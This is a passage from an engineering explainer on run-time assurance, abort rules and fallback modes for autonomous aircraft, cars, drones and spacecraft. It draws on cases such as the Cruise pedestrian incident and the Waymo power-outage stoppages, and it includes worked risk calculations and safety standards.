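A system that is unsure of its position may not need to stop immediately. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how engineers at Collins Aerospace used an intermediate mode to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway or taxiway. A neural network steered the aircraft by using camera images to estimate its distance from the centre line, much like TaxiNet in the earlier example.

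Three monitors estimated the same distance without using the network. One added up the movements measured by GPS, another found the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third calculated movement from the aircraft's acceleration. A selector continually chose the monitor whose estimate had the highest confidence. It normally used GPS, switched to the image-based monitor if GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and used the acceleration-based monitor if neither was available.

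A contingency manager then issued one of three commands.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| NORMAL | The network guides the aircraft at its usual speed |
| SLOW | The aircraft continues at a lower speed |
| HALT | The aircraft stops |

The choice depended on where the aircraft was and where it would stop if it braked. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data, which helped decide whether the aircraft could return to normal after a SLOW or HALT command. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that both were correct.

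SLOW helps partly because a slower aircraft needs less room to stop. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line. A monitor estimates that it is 3 metres from the line, with an error of up to 2 metres, and it is drifting outwards by 1 metre for every 10 metres it travels. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second, it travels another 25 metres and could stop 7.5 metres from the line. From 5 metres per second, it travels another 6.25 metres and stops at most about 5.6 metres from the line. At the same position, the slower aircraft can therefore tolerate almost 2 metres more uncertainty before it has to halt.

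Slowing down also gives the network more time to improve its estimate and the monitors more time to reduce their uncertainty. At half speed, a camera takes twice as many images of each stretch of taxiway. The extra time can prevent an unnecessary stop, which matters because an aircraft stopped on a runway blocks other traffic.

More time does not help every monitor, though. The acceleration-based monitor adds up small errors, so its position estimate gets worse until another monitor corrects it. If its sensor has a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error after 100 metres is 0.5 metres at 10 metres per second and 2 metres at 5 metres per second. If this is the only monitor still working, halting early may be better than continuing slowly.

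To test the safeguard, the engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. These runs show that the design can work with a poor network, but they are too few to establish how often it would fail.

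### Where should a driverless car stop?

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state in which the risk of a crash is acceptably low. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets requirements for the two simplest types, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. The difference matters on a bend because a car that brakes in a straight line for 112 metres on a curve with a 500-metre radius ends up about 12 metres to the side of its original path.

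The right place to stop depends on the road and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, stop gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow shuttle in a town might have to stop immediately if its forward laser scanner is damaged, because it may no longer detect people in front of it.

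The definition becomes ambiguous when the driving system is damaged. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2022) distinguishes the condition a system can still attain from the one people should expect of it. The expected condition depends on the rest of the vehicle and its surroundings, but not on the driving system's abilities. Suppose a software fault leaves a car unable to change lanes on a motorway with a clear hard shoulder. The best it can do is stop in its lane, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. The car should still stop in its lane if that is the safest action left, but a driving system designed to handle its own failures without a human driver has then failed.

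If engineers verifying a system count any stop it can achieve as a success, the system can pass its tests by stopping in a live traffic lane every time.

International rules leave manufacturers much of the choice about how a driverless vehicle should degrade. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The drafts specify when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition" but not how, according to a drafting document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. In this condition, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what the system can do.

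The regulation is not yet in force. United Nations (2026), the formal notice dated 30 July, gives the countries concerned six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted after that unless more than one-fifth of them object.

SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal the engineering association made in April while the rules were being drafted, points out that the draft required manufacturers to report when a vehicle failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reached that condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way. Such a rule would miss some of the most useful evidence about fallbacks, because a vehicle that narrowly missed a cyclist while pulling over would still count as having stopped successfully.

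### When a car should not pull over

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks later.

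Cruise explained the cause in its recall report to the US road safety regulator that November. The collision-detection software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car followed its procedure for side collisions, which was to move out of traffic. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that with the new version the car would have stayed still.

Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. It was dangerous here because the car moved without identifying what was underneath it. A fallback chosen by diagnosing the problem is only as reliable as the diagnosis, and a collision can put a person where the sensors have a poor view.

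The car had already stopped, so pulling over meant switching from one degraded mode to another. That switch needed its own condition, such as positive evidence that nobody was under or touching the car. Waiting for that evidence usually blocks traffic for a few minutes, while moving too soon can kill someone. But a car that has stopped on a railway crossing may have to move even if it is unsure about its surroundings, so designers can't simply replace pulling over with staying put as the universal fallback.

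### When a whole fleet needs help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that several driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation that they have made the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

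Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request for help, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If five requests arrive each minute, cars rarely have to wait. If 30 arrive each minute, a backlog grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that then asks for help has to wait 15 minutes.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. They failed at a larger scale because one event caused many cars to need help at once, which a test of a single car at a dark junction would not have revealed. Bloomfield and colleagues had listed a similar risk in their templates, that overzealous safeguards can make the wider system unsafe.

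Stanford CIS observed that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat each car separately. Stopping in its lane may be acceptable for a single car, but 50 cars doing so can block ambulances and fire engines.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests to remote staff, but it also removes a human check from some crossings, so the car's judgement at dark junctions has to be more reliable. Waymo could also limit how many cars enter an affected area based on how many requests the staff can answer. Cars already on the road would still need a safe response if no answer came in time, such as parking before the junction.

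California has since changed its rules, as the California DMV announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must now respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can restrict driverless vehicles' access to certain areas during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. These restrictions can keep more cars from entering an area where the traffic lights have failed, but cars already inside still need a way to leave or park without waiting for help.

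## When should a mission be aborted, and how is a safe way out kept open?

A drone with a failing motor cannot wait for help the way a parked driverless taxi can. It has to finish its task or fly home, and it may crash either way. Engineers can work out which option is better from the failure rate, the time each option takes, and the value of the task compared with the drone. To keep the option of flying home, the drone also has to check before going farther that it will still be able to get back.

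### A simple abort rule

Suppose a drone has a known defect and fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. It needs r more hours to finish its mission, including the flight home, or a hours to abort and fly straight home. A completed mission is worth V, and losing the drone costs L. The probability of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), so the expected values are

continue: V·e^(−λr) − L(1 − e^(−λr))

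abort: −L(1 − e^(−λa))

Continuing is at least as good if (V + L)e^(−λr) ≥ L·e^(−λa), which gives

r − a ≤ (1/λ)·ln(1 + V/L)

The left side is the extra time the drone would spend in the air. If λ is 0.1 per hour and the mission is worth a quarter as much as the drone, the limit is 10 × ln(1.25), or 2.23 hours. A drone that is one hour from home should therefore finish a mission that needs three more hours, but abort one that needs four.

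Doubling the failure rate halves the limit. The mission's value has a weaker effect because it appears inside a logarithm. A mission worth as much as the drone raises the limit to 6.9 hours, and one worth ten times as much raises it to 24 hours. If a crash could kill someone, L is much larger, and with V/L at 0.01 the limit is six minutes.

Usually nobody knows for certain that the drone is defective. Let p be the probability of a defect, and suppose a healthy drone never fails. Aborting is then better if

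p > V / [(V + L)(1 − e^(−λr)) − L(1 − e^(−λa))]

With six hours left, a one-hour flight home, and the same failure rate and values as before, the drone should abort once p exceeds about 0.53. This threshold assumes that the drone must either abort now or finish the mission. It could also fly for another minute and check its sensors again before deciding, which makes the best policy harder to calculate.

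### Aborting on imperfect warnings

In *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, Sun, Hu and Ye (2025) solve this harder problem for a system that can be healthy, defective or failed. A failure is immediately obvious, but the system has to infer a defect from unreliable signals. After each signal, it updates the probability of a defect, then aborts or continues until the next signal.

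In the case study, a warning light turns red in 89.9% of checks on a defective drone, but also in 26.3% of checks on a healthy one. If the probability of a defect starts at 10% and the light's errors are independent, one red light raises it to 28% and a second raises it to 56%, which would be enough to abort in the example above. If the third light is green, the probability falls to 15%.

Most defects become more dangerous with time, so a constant failure rate does not describe them well. Sun and colleagues therefore divide each condition into a chain of stages, which can approximate almost any pattern of failure times. They prove that as the stages become finer, the resulting decisions converge to the best possible ones.

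Early in a mission, the best policy is to abort once a defect is likely enough. Near the end, if defects get worse with time, the best policy is never to abort, even when a defect is certain, because finishing takes little longer than turning back. Sun and colleagues also prove that aborting is never worthwhile if the whole mission, including the return, takes at most (1/λ)·ln(1 + V/L), where λ is the failure rate in the worst stage. This limit is the simple rule with a return time of zero.

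Their theorem also allows for a middle period in which a drone should abort if its condition is poor but continue if it is very poor. They explain that a drone close to failure would probably crash on the way home as well. The simple rule gives a reason to doubt that such a drone should continue. If the failure rate in the earlier example rises to one per hour, the limit shrinks to 13 minutes, which strengthens the case for turning back. With six hours of work left and one hour to fly home, the drone has a 37% chance of getting home and a 0.25% chance of finishing. The theorem does not show that the middle period ever occurs, since the range of conditions for it may be empty.

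The case study simulates a drone that flies 25 minutes to a power line in the mountains and inspects it for 135 minutes. Losing the drone and failing to complete the mission each carry a penalty of 2,000. Failures are much more common in the simulation than in reality, so the results are useful for comparing policies but don't predict real losses. The table shows results from 10,000 simulated missions in which some defects led to failure quickly and others slowly.

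| Abort policy | Average cost | Missions completed | Drones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' policy | 1,116 | 68.8% | 24.6% |
| Abort after a set number of red lights within a set period | 1,293 | 62.1% | 26.8% |
| Abort when the predicted remaining life is too short | 1,249 | 67.0% | 29.4% |
| Best policy for a model with constant failure rates | 1,295 | 62.4% | 27.2% |

The alternatives cost 12% to 16% more. When defects developed at a more similar pace, they cost only 5% to 8% more, so a simple rule may be good enough if engineers know roughly how long a defective drone will last. The better policy took almost six hours to compute before the flight, but the drone can apply it in real time. The policy also requires the distribution of failure times, which engineers may not have for a new design.

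### The point of no return

Every abort rule assumes that the system can still get home. Suppose a drone has a 30-minute battery and flies at 10 metres per second. In still air it can fly outwards for 15 minutes before it has to turn back. With a tailwind of 2 metres per second, it flies out at 12 metres per second but returns at only 8, so it has to turn back after 12 minutes. If it turns back after 15, it runs out of power 3.6 kilometres from home.

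At the twelfth minute, the drone shows no visible change, still has 60% of its charge and has broken no rule. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same problem over a much shorter time, with an aircraft that is still just over the required 30 metres from its leader but closing too fast to turn, climb or descend out of the way. The backup manoeuvres described earlier deal with such cases seconds in advance. On a long mission, the same check must also cover fuel, weather and the condition of the route home.

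### Exploring without getting stranded

A robot exploring unknown ground cannot plan its route home in advance, because it doesn't yet know which ground is safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) addresses this problem by dividing the surroundings into a finite number of states, such as squares on a map. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates values at unvisited places from nearby measurements, to predict how safe each square is and how far off that prediction could be.

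The robot may enter a square only if the square is safe even by the cautious estimate and the robot can reach it and return from it through safe squares. To find the squares from which the robot can return, the algorithm starts with those already known to be safe. It then repeatedly adds every safe square that is one step from a square already in the set, provided the robot can take that step back, until there are no more to add.

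Suppose a rover can drive down the steep side of a crater but not back up, and a gentle ramp leads out on the far side. Until the rover knows the ramp is safe, the crater floor fails the return test, even if the floor is flat. Once the ramp passes, the algorithm adds the top of the ramp, then the ramp, then the floor to the places the rover can return from, and the rover may drive in. If the rover can measure the ramp only from inside the crater, it will never enter. Requiring a guaranteed way out can therefore permanently prevent the rover from visiting some safe places.

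*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) extends the idea to vehicles that cannot stop or turn instantly. Its planner considers only places the vehicle can reach safely and then leave for a known safe set within a fixed time. It chooses one of these where the safety estimate is still uncertain, measures there, and repeats. Exploration provably ends after a limited number of measurements. By then, the uncertainty is below a chosen level everywhere the vehicle can safely visit and return from.

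A return route may also close while the robot is away. A robot could cross a tidal causeway at noon and find it under water at one o'clock. Because places that were safe before may no longer be, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) requires the robot to be able to reach a place that will be safe at the next step. Without this requirement, the robot could end up with no safe action.

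### Spacecraft approaches that allow for engine failure

If a spacecraft's engines fail as it approaches a space station, it cannot stop drifting. A spacecraft 5 kilometres away and moving straight towards the station at 0.1 metres per second would hit it within 14 hours. An approach is passively safe if the spacecraft would miss the station for a specified time after losing all thrust.

Engineers can check at design time whether a spacecraft could abort safely. Chan and Mitra (2017), in *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission*, modelled a spacecraft that follows different rules in each phase of its approach. Existing verification tools could show, for a range of starting conditions, that the spacecraft would meet its requirements and would not hit the target if its propulsion stopped.

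Elango, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit*, build passive safety into route planning. Their example is a 48-hour approach to Gateway, a planned space station in a long, narrow orbit around the Moon. At every moment, the spacecraft must be able to drift for 24 hours without entering a forbidden zone around the station. The zone first extends 10 kilometres from the station, then shrinks to 1 kilometre and finally to 200 metres.

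The algorithm starts from a rough guess, such as a straight path. It calculates which positions and velocities near that path would make the spacecraft drift into the zone, then finds the path that avoids them with the least fuel. It repeats both steps from the new path until the path stops changing. The condition also applies during each engine burn, so the spacecraft stays safe if a burn ends early. The condition does not cover an engine that fires in the wrong direction.

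In 1,000 simulated approaches with navigation and engine errors, no spacecraft broke the drift rule. By the 3/n rule, the probability of a violation under the simulated conditions is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The spacecraft had to take a roundabout route, with an average total velocity change of 26.3 metres per second. The method cannot find a route from every starting point, but operators can check before the approach begins that it has found one.

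NASA has since shifted its focus from Gateway to a base on the lunar surface, but it plans to use the same kind of orbit for CAPSTONE 02, a test with two small spacecraft that should launch in late 2027. The spacecraft will plan their own manoeuvres on board using the method in *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Down, Plaks and colleagues, 2026). The software chooses a manoeuvre that brings one spacecraft close to the other but keeps it outside a 200-metre sphere with 99% confidence. It then simulates 48 hours of drift. If the spacecraft would drift into the sphere, the software adds a constraint for that moment and plans again. If this is not enough, it assumes larger engine errors and repeats the process.

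If a fault makes the drift unsafe anyway, the spacecraft can perform an active abort by firing its engines so that, with 99% confidence, it is moving away from the target. At least where the spacecraft move in nearly straight lines, they then get no closer than they were at the moment of the abort. Down and colleagues tested the approach and arrival in two sets of 100 simulations, one far from the Moon and one close to it. The spacecraft met its safety constraints in both sets, and each calculation took less than a second. But 100 runs can only show that the probability of failure is at most about 3%, and these runs simulated normal approaches rather than aborts.

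Passive safety requires a route to be safe even if no engine works, which rules out many efficient routes. *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) prioritizes active safety, which requires only that the remaining thrusters can steer the spacecraft clear. The planner can then choose from more routes, but it has to consider which thrusters might fail. With 12 thrusters, there are 4,096 combinations of working and failed ones. Allowing for at most two failures reduces this to 79.

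*Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (2024) calculates in advance where such an escape is possible. It works backwards from the end of the safety period and keeps only the states from which some command within the reduced thrust leads to the next set, whatever the disturbance. The sets have six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity. Any approximation of a set may leave out safe states but must not include unsafe ones. An active abort still fails if every engine is dead, so cautious planners might rely on active aborts far from the station and require passive safety close by.

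### Choosing an emergency landing site

A damaged aircraft may be unable to reach its base, so its way out is a landing site within range. Suppose an aeroplane without engine power glides 9 metres for every metre of height it loses, and needs 200 metres of height to line up for landing. At 8 kilometres from the nearest runway, it has to be at least 1,089 metres up to land there. An aircraft that stays above the required height at every point on its route can always glide to a landing site.

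If several landing sites are within range, the system has to choose between them. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, reviews an earlier method for this called Assured Contingency Landing Management. The method assesses how well the aircraft can still be controlled and which sites it can reach, then chooses the landing strategy that scores best on population, air traffic and distance.

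A system that Ancel and colleagues developed at NASA decides whether a small drone should land. About once a second, it estimates the probability that the drone will go out of control. It also predicts where the drone would crash and how likely the crash would be to kill or seriously injure someone. It then uses a table to choose a response based on these estimates.

| Probability of losing control | Casualty probability below 25% | 25% to 75% | 75% or more |
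|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Land now | Land now | Land now |
| 10% to 50% | Continue | Return or land at a prepared site | Land now |
| 1% to 10% | Continue | Return or land at a prepared site | Return or land at a prepared site |
| Below 1% | Continue | Continue | Ask the operator or continue |

In a test flight in March 2022, the drone flew a triangular route over a virtual city. At one point, simulated wind put the probability of losing control at 10%, and the casualty probability was 31%, so the system recommended returning. A little later the wind was the same, but a building would have sheltered the people below, so the system recommended continuing. When the estimated battery life fell below two minutes, the system recommended landing at once. A separate monitor recommended hovering because buildings were close, but landing had a higher priority.

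The flight tested only the system's choices, because the system was not sending commands to the autopilot. The battery warning came when the casualty probability was 71%, so landing immediately might have put the drone down among people. The system's final check covers whether the autopilot can carry out the chosen command, but not whether the ground is clear. The self-landing helicopter described earlier did check this, by scanning its landing site throughout the approach.

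### Safe commands that make the mission impossible

A vehicle can become unable to complete its mission without being in danger. Suppose an electric van has enough charge for 20 kilometres. It has to deliver medicine 6 kilometres away and then drive 11 kilometres to its depot, so it has 3 kilometres to spare. If it drives 2 kilometres in the wrong direction, it has 19 kilometres left to drive but charge for only 18. A monitor that checks for collisions and lane departures would not detect this problem.

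In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this kind of failure in a driving simulator. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel. The researchers inserted faults into its high-level commands to make it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste fuel.

One monitor for an autonomous car predicts where each command would lead over several steps. It rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission. After a rejection, the car slows down and keeps to its lane. The tests used the same 108 runs for each monitor.

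| Monitor | Missions completed | Detection rate for impossible missions | Rate of restricted-area violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Prediction of vehicle safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Prediction of vehicle safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The monitor that checked the mission rules only in the current state detected many faults, but the system completed no more missions with it than with no monitor, because the monitor often acted after the mission had become impossible. With the full monitor, the system completed 52% of missions when the monitor predicted one step ahead and 72% when it predicted four, but predicting eight added almost nothing. On trips without faults, the full monitor rejected 1% to 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it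 predicted.

About 30 runs still failed with the full monitor. The fallback took over in all of them but could not complete the mission, and 80% included a violation of vehicle safety. Slowing down in the same lane does not get a car back to a checkpoint it has passed. A better monitor would therefore help less than a fallback that can plan a new route.

The simple abort rule shows why this kind of monitor also matters for safety. Once a mission has become impossible, V and the limit on extra time are both zero, so a defective system should turn back immediately. It can do so only if the monitor has detected that the mission is impossible.

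### When aborting is the dangerous option

An aeroplane that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 3 can abort its take-off on a 2,000-metre runway only up to about 69 metres per second. Pilots therefore work out a decision speed before take-off. If an engine fails above that speed, they normally continue, because the aircraft can still climb on its remaining engines but would run off the end of the runway if it tried to stop.

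The simple rule can include this danger. If the abort manoeuvre itself causes a loss with probability q, the limit becomes

r − a ≤ (1/λ)·ln[(1 + V/L)/(1 − q)]

With a 10% risk, the limit in the first example rises from 2.23 to about 3.3 hours.

Returning may also strain the system more than continuing. Sun and colleagues assume that aborting does not change the failure rate, but a drone with a weak motor might have to fly home against the wind, whereas continuing would take it downwind to a landing site. Suppose flying home doubles its failure rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per hour. If home is one hour away and the landing site is four hours away, the drone should continue. With equal failure rates, it should abort.

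Some aborts replace one risk with another for people who cannot leave. If a heart-lung machine develops a fault during surgery, the staff may have to turn it by hand, which Sun and colleagues describe as less effective and less reliable. Passive safety avoids much of this problem for spacecraft, because the spacecraft can abort by taking no action and doesn't depend on any further system working.

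### Who decides when communication is lost?

A system may have to decide whether to abort when nobody can reach it, and the loss of contact may itself be the reason to abort. According to Ancel and colleagues, most small drones fly back to their launch point if they lose their link to the operator. In their system, the response depends on what the drone loses. If it loses its control link, it returns or lands at a prepared site. If it loses only the link to its mission-planning software, it hovers. If it loses navigation, it lands at once, because it cannot reliably fly home without a known position.

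Armed forces have long had to deal with subordinates who are out of contact. Under mission command, an approach that began in the Prussian army, a commander states the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risk, and subordinates make their own decisions within those limits. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose a similar relationship between people and military robots. They argue that the more common demand for "meaningful human control" assumes people will direct machines in detail, which becomes impractical as the machines gain autonomy.

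For aborts, this would mean that operators choose the value of the mission, the acceptable risk and the permitted landing sites beforehand, and the system decides during the mission whether to abort. The operators would remain responsible for those choices. This is reasonable in situations they considered. But mission command also relies on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the purpose, and Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can follow some of its principles only in certain contexts. An abort rule uses only the numbers it was given, so it cannot consider what the commander would have wanted in an unforeseen situation, as an officer can.

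It is therefore safer to let a system give up a task on its own than to let it take new risks to complete one. For example, a drone without contact might be free to return early but not to cross a crowded area that its operator had not approved. The operator's numbers can also go out of date. If a drone is carrying medicine and the patient's condition worsens after contact is lost, V rises, but the drone still uses the old value. Operators can limit this problem by deciding how long their instructions remain valid and what the system should do when they expire.

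## Who checks the safeguards, and what do regulators accept as evidence?

A monitor or backup controller can also fail, so engineers have to verify it before they deploy it. Regulators expect to see the evidence before they approve a system, and many also expect the manufacturer to update that evidence as the software and surroundings change.

### How much a safeguard reduces the risk

Suppose a drone's primary controller causes a danger once in 10,000 hours. The monitor misses 1% of dangers, and the backup controller fails in 0.1% of the cases it has to handle. Harm occurs if the monitor misses the danger, or if it detects the danger and the backup then fails:

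10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The safeguard reduces the rate of harm from once in 10,000 hours to about once in 910,000 hours. Most of the remaining risk comes from dangers the monitor misses. A perfect backup would lower the rate only to about once in 1 million hours, while a monitor that missed 0.1% of dangers would lower it to about once in 5 million hours.

This calculation is valid only if the monitor misses 1% of the dangers that this particular controller causes. Suppose 5% of those dangers come from a faulty altitude sensor that the monitor also uses. The sensor reads too high, so the controller flies too low and the monitor detects nothing wrong. The monitor now misses all of these cases, and the rate becomes

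10⁻⁴ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.011) ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is more than five times the original estimate. Improving the monitor so that it misses only 0.1% of the other dangers would now reduce the risk by 14%, instead of 82%. A separate altitude sensor for the monitor would help much more, as long as the two sensors do not share a power supply or fail in the same weather.

The calculation also leaves out harm from needless interventions. A manoeuvre triggered by a false alarm could, for example, land the drone on a road. If the monitor raises a false alarm every 100 hours and one in 1,000 of the resulting manoeuvres causes harm, this adds a risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour, nine times the risk in the first calculation.

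Independence is hard to achieve. Neogi, Young and Dill write in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* that a monitor should be independent of the system it observes, and that engineers should verify it by conventional means to a higher standard than that system. They describe how NASA did this for the previous section's drone, which decides for itself when to land. The safeguard ran separately from the drone's commercial autopilot. Engineers identified more than 90,000 possible software test cases, of which 472 were relevant failures. After removing duplicates, they tested the remaining 92 with flight logs and a simulator, fixed the errors they found and repeated all the tests.

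However, the safeguard sent its hover and land commands to the commercial autopilot, the only software on board not developed to NASA's standards. A fault in the autopilot could therefore endanger the drone and also prevent the safeguard from recovering it.

### Comparing safeguards by assurance efficacy

Neogi and colleagues propose the term "assurance efficacy" for how much a safeguard reduces the risk from a hazard in operation, compared with the same system without the safeguard. In the first calculation above, the safeguard removes about 99% of the risk.

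Neogi and colleagues warn against turning assurance efficacy into a single score for ranking safeguards. Suppose a parachute halves the harm done by each crash, and a monitor halves the number of crashes. Both halve the expected harm, but the researchers would call them incomparable because one reduces the severity of crashes and the other reduces their likelihood. Assurance efficacy therefore gives only a partial order, meaning that some pairs of safeguards can't be ranked.

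Adding up risks from different hazards can also be misleading. Designers could reasonably choose a safeguard that makes a deadly hazard survivable over one that reduces the total risk by more but leaves people exposed to that hazard.

Risk figures for a system that exists only as a concept are also hard to validate, because they may leave out rare events, unforeseen interactions and false assumptions. Neogi and colleagues suggest that simplicity may be a useful sign of quality. A single, independent response to a single hazard may be more trustworthy than several responses with complicated rules for choosing between them. Neogi and colleagues have not yet defined or validated measures of this kind, so a regulator could not simply require a certain level of assurance efficacy.

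### The aviation standard for run-time assurance

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21) describes how to build a safeguard around a function that engineers cannot verify by the usual aviation methods. The standard, written mainly for drones, first appeared in 2017, and the 2021 revision is still active. A companion standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software Used in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), is meant partly for drones whose risk is too low to justify conventional software requirements.

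F3269-21 calls the primary controller the "complex function" and surrounds it with four trusted components.

| Component | Task |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks the data before the other trusted components use it |
| Safety monitor | Decides whether the primary controller or a backup should be in control |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source at a time |
| Recovery function | Acts as the backup controller; there may be several |

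The input manager checks whether each value is possible, so it would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees. It also checks whether independent measurements agree, even when the data come from trusted sources. For example, if the GPS position moves 100 metres in a second but the speed sensor reads 10 metres per second, at least one of them is wrong.

Designers have to define two limits. The system must never cross the outer limit, called the predefined bounds. The backup takes over at an inner limit, called the trigger threshold. Suppose a drone must stay within 100 metres of its operator. If it flies at up to 10 metres per second, needs 20 metres to stop, and may respond half a second late, the threshold has to be at 75 metres or less. The standard describes four scenarios, which the table applies to this drone.

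| Scenario | What the drone does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stays within 75 metres | The primary controller stays in control |
| B | Passes 75 metres, and the backup brings it back | The primary controller regains control |
| C | Passes 75 metres and remains between 75 and 100 metres | The backup stays in control, and the drone is still safe |
| D | Passes 100 metres | The safeguard has failed |

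Scenario C might occur if the primary controller kept trying to fly the drone outwards. But if the drone has to hover there for long, its battery becomes a new hazard that needs its own monitor.

The safeguard works only in conditions where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. The standard defines this coverage as

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of conditions that one recovery function can handle, and each M is the set of conditions in which one monitor can detect a problem. The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ gives the conditions they share.

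Suppose a drone's monitor can detect a loss of control at heights of up to 100 metres. One recovery function can land the drone from below 20 metres, and another can open a parachute above 30 metres. The coverage is then 0 to 20 metres and 30 to 100 metres. Above 100 metres the monitor might miss the problem. Between 20 and 30 metres it would detect the problem, but neither recovery function could help.

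The standard requires designers to make sure the safeguard is used only within its coverage. The drone could easily stay below 100 metres, but it has to pass through the gap between 20 and 30 metres on every climb and descent. Its designers would need a parachute that opens faster or a landing function that works from higher up.

Engineers do all of this work at design time. A condition counts towards the coverage only if they have shown in advance that the monitor or recovery function works in that condition. They also have to verify every trusted component, which means every part except the primary controller, to the level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, and make sure that the system detects and handles failures of those components.

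### Proving that the switch happens in time

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, developed a general proof for safeguards of the Simplex type at NASA. A theorem prover checks every step, and the primary controller can be a black box. To apply the proof to a particular drone, engineers have to show that:

- the drone starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the backup could already take over safely
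- the drone stays safe while the primary controller is in charge, and the backup can still take over safely whenever the monitor's condition fails
- the backup keeps the drone safe from any state in which it takes over.

The second point depends on how often the monitor checks. In one of the researchers' three examples, two drones fly straight towards each other, and the backup moves one sideways. Suppose the drones must stay 50 metres apart, each flies at up to 10 metres per second, and the backup can accelerate a drone sideways at 4 metres per second squared. Moving 50 metres aside takes √(2 × 50/4) = 5 seconds.

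If the monitor checks every half second, the backup may start half a second late. The drones could then approach each other at 20 metres per second for 5.5 seconds, so the backup has to take over when they are 50 + 20 × 5.5 = 160 metres apart. With a check every two seconds, the distance rises to 190 metres. In another example, where one drone follows another, the researchers found out only during the proof that they had to limit the time between checks.

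The proof holds for any primary controller that meets the proof's assumptions. In the head-on example, the assumptions are that neither drone exceeds its top speed and that the oncoming drone flies straight. Something other than the unverified controller should therefore enforce the speed limit, or at least check that it is obeyed.

### Proving that the monitor's code is correct

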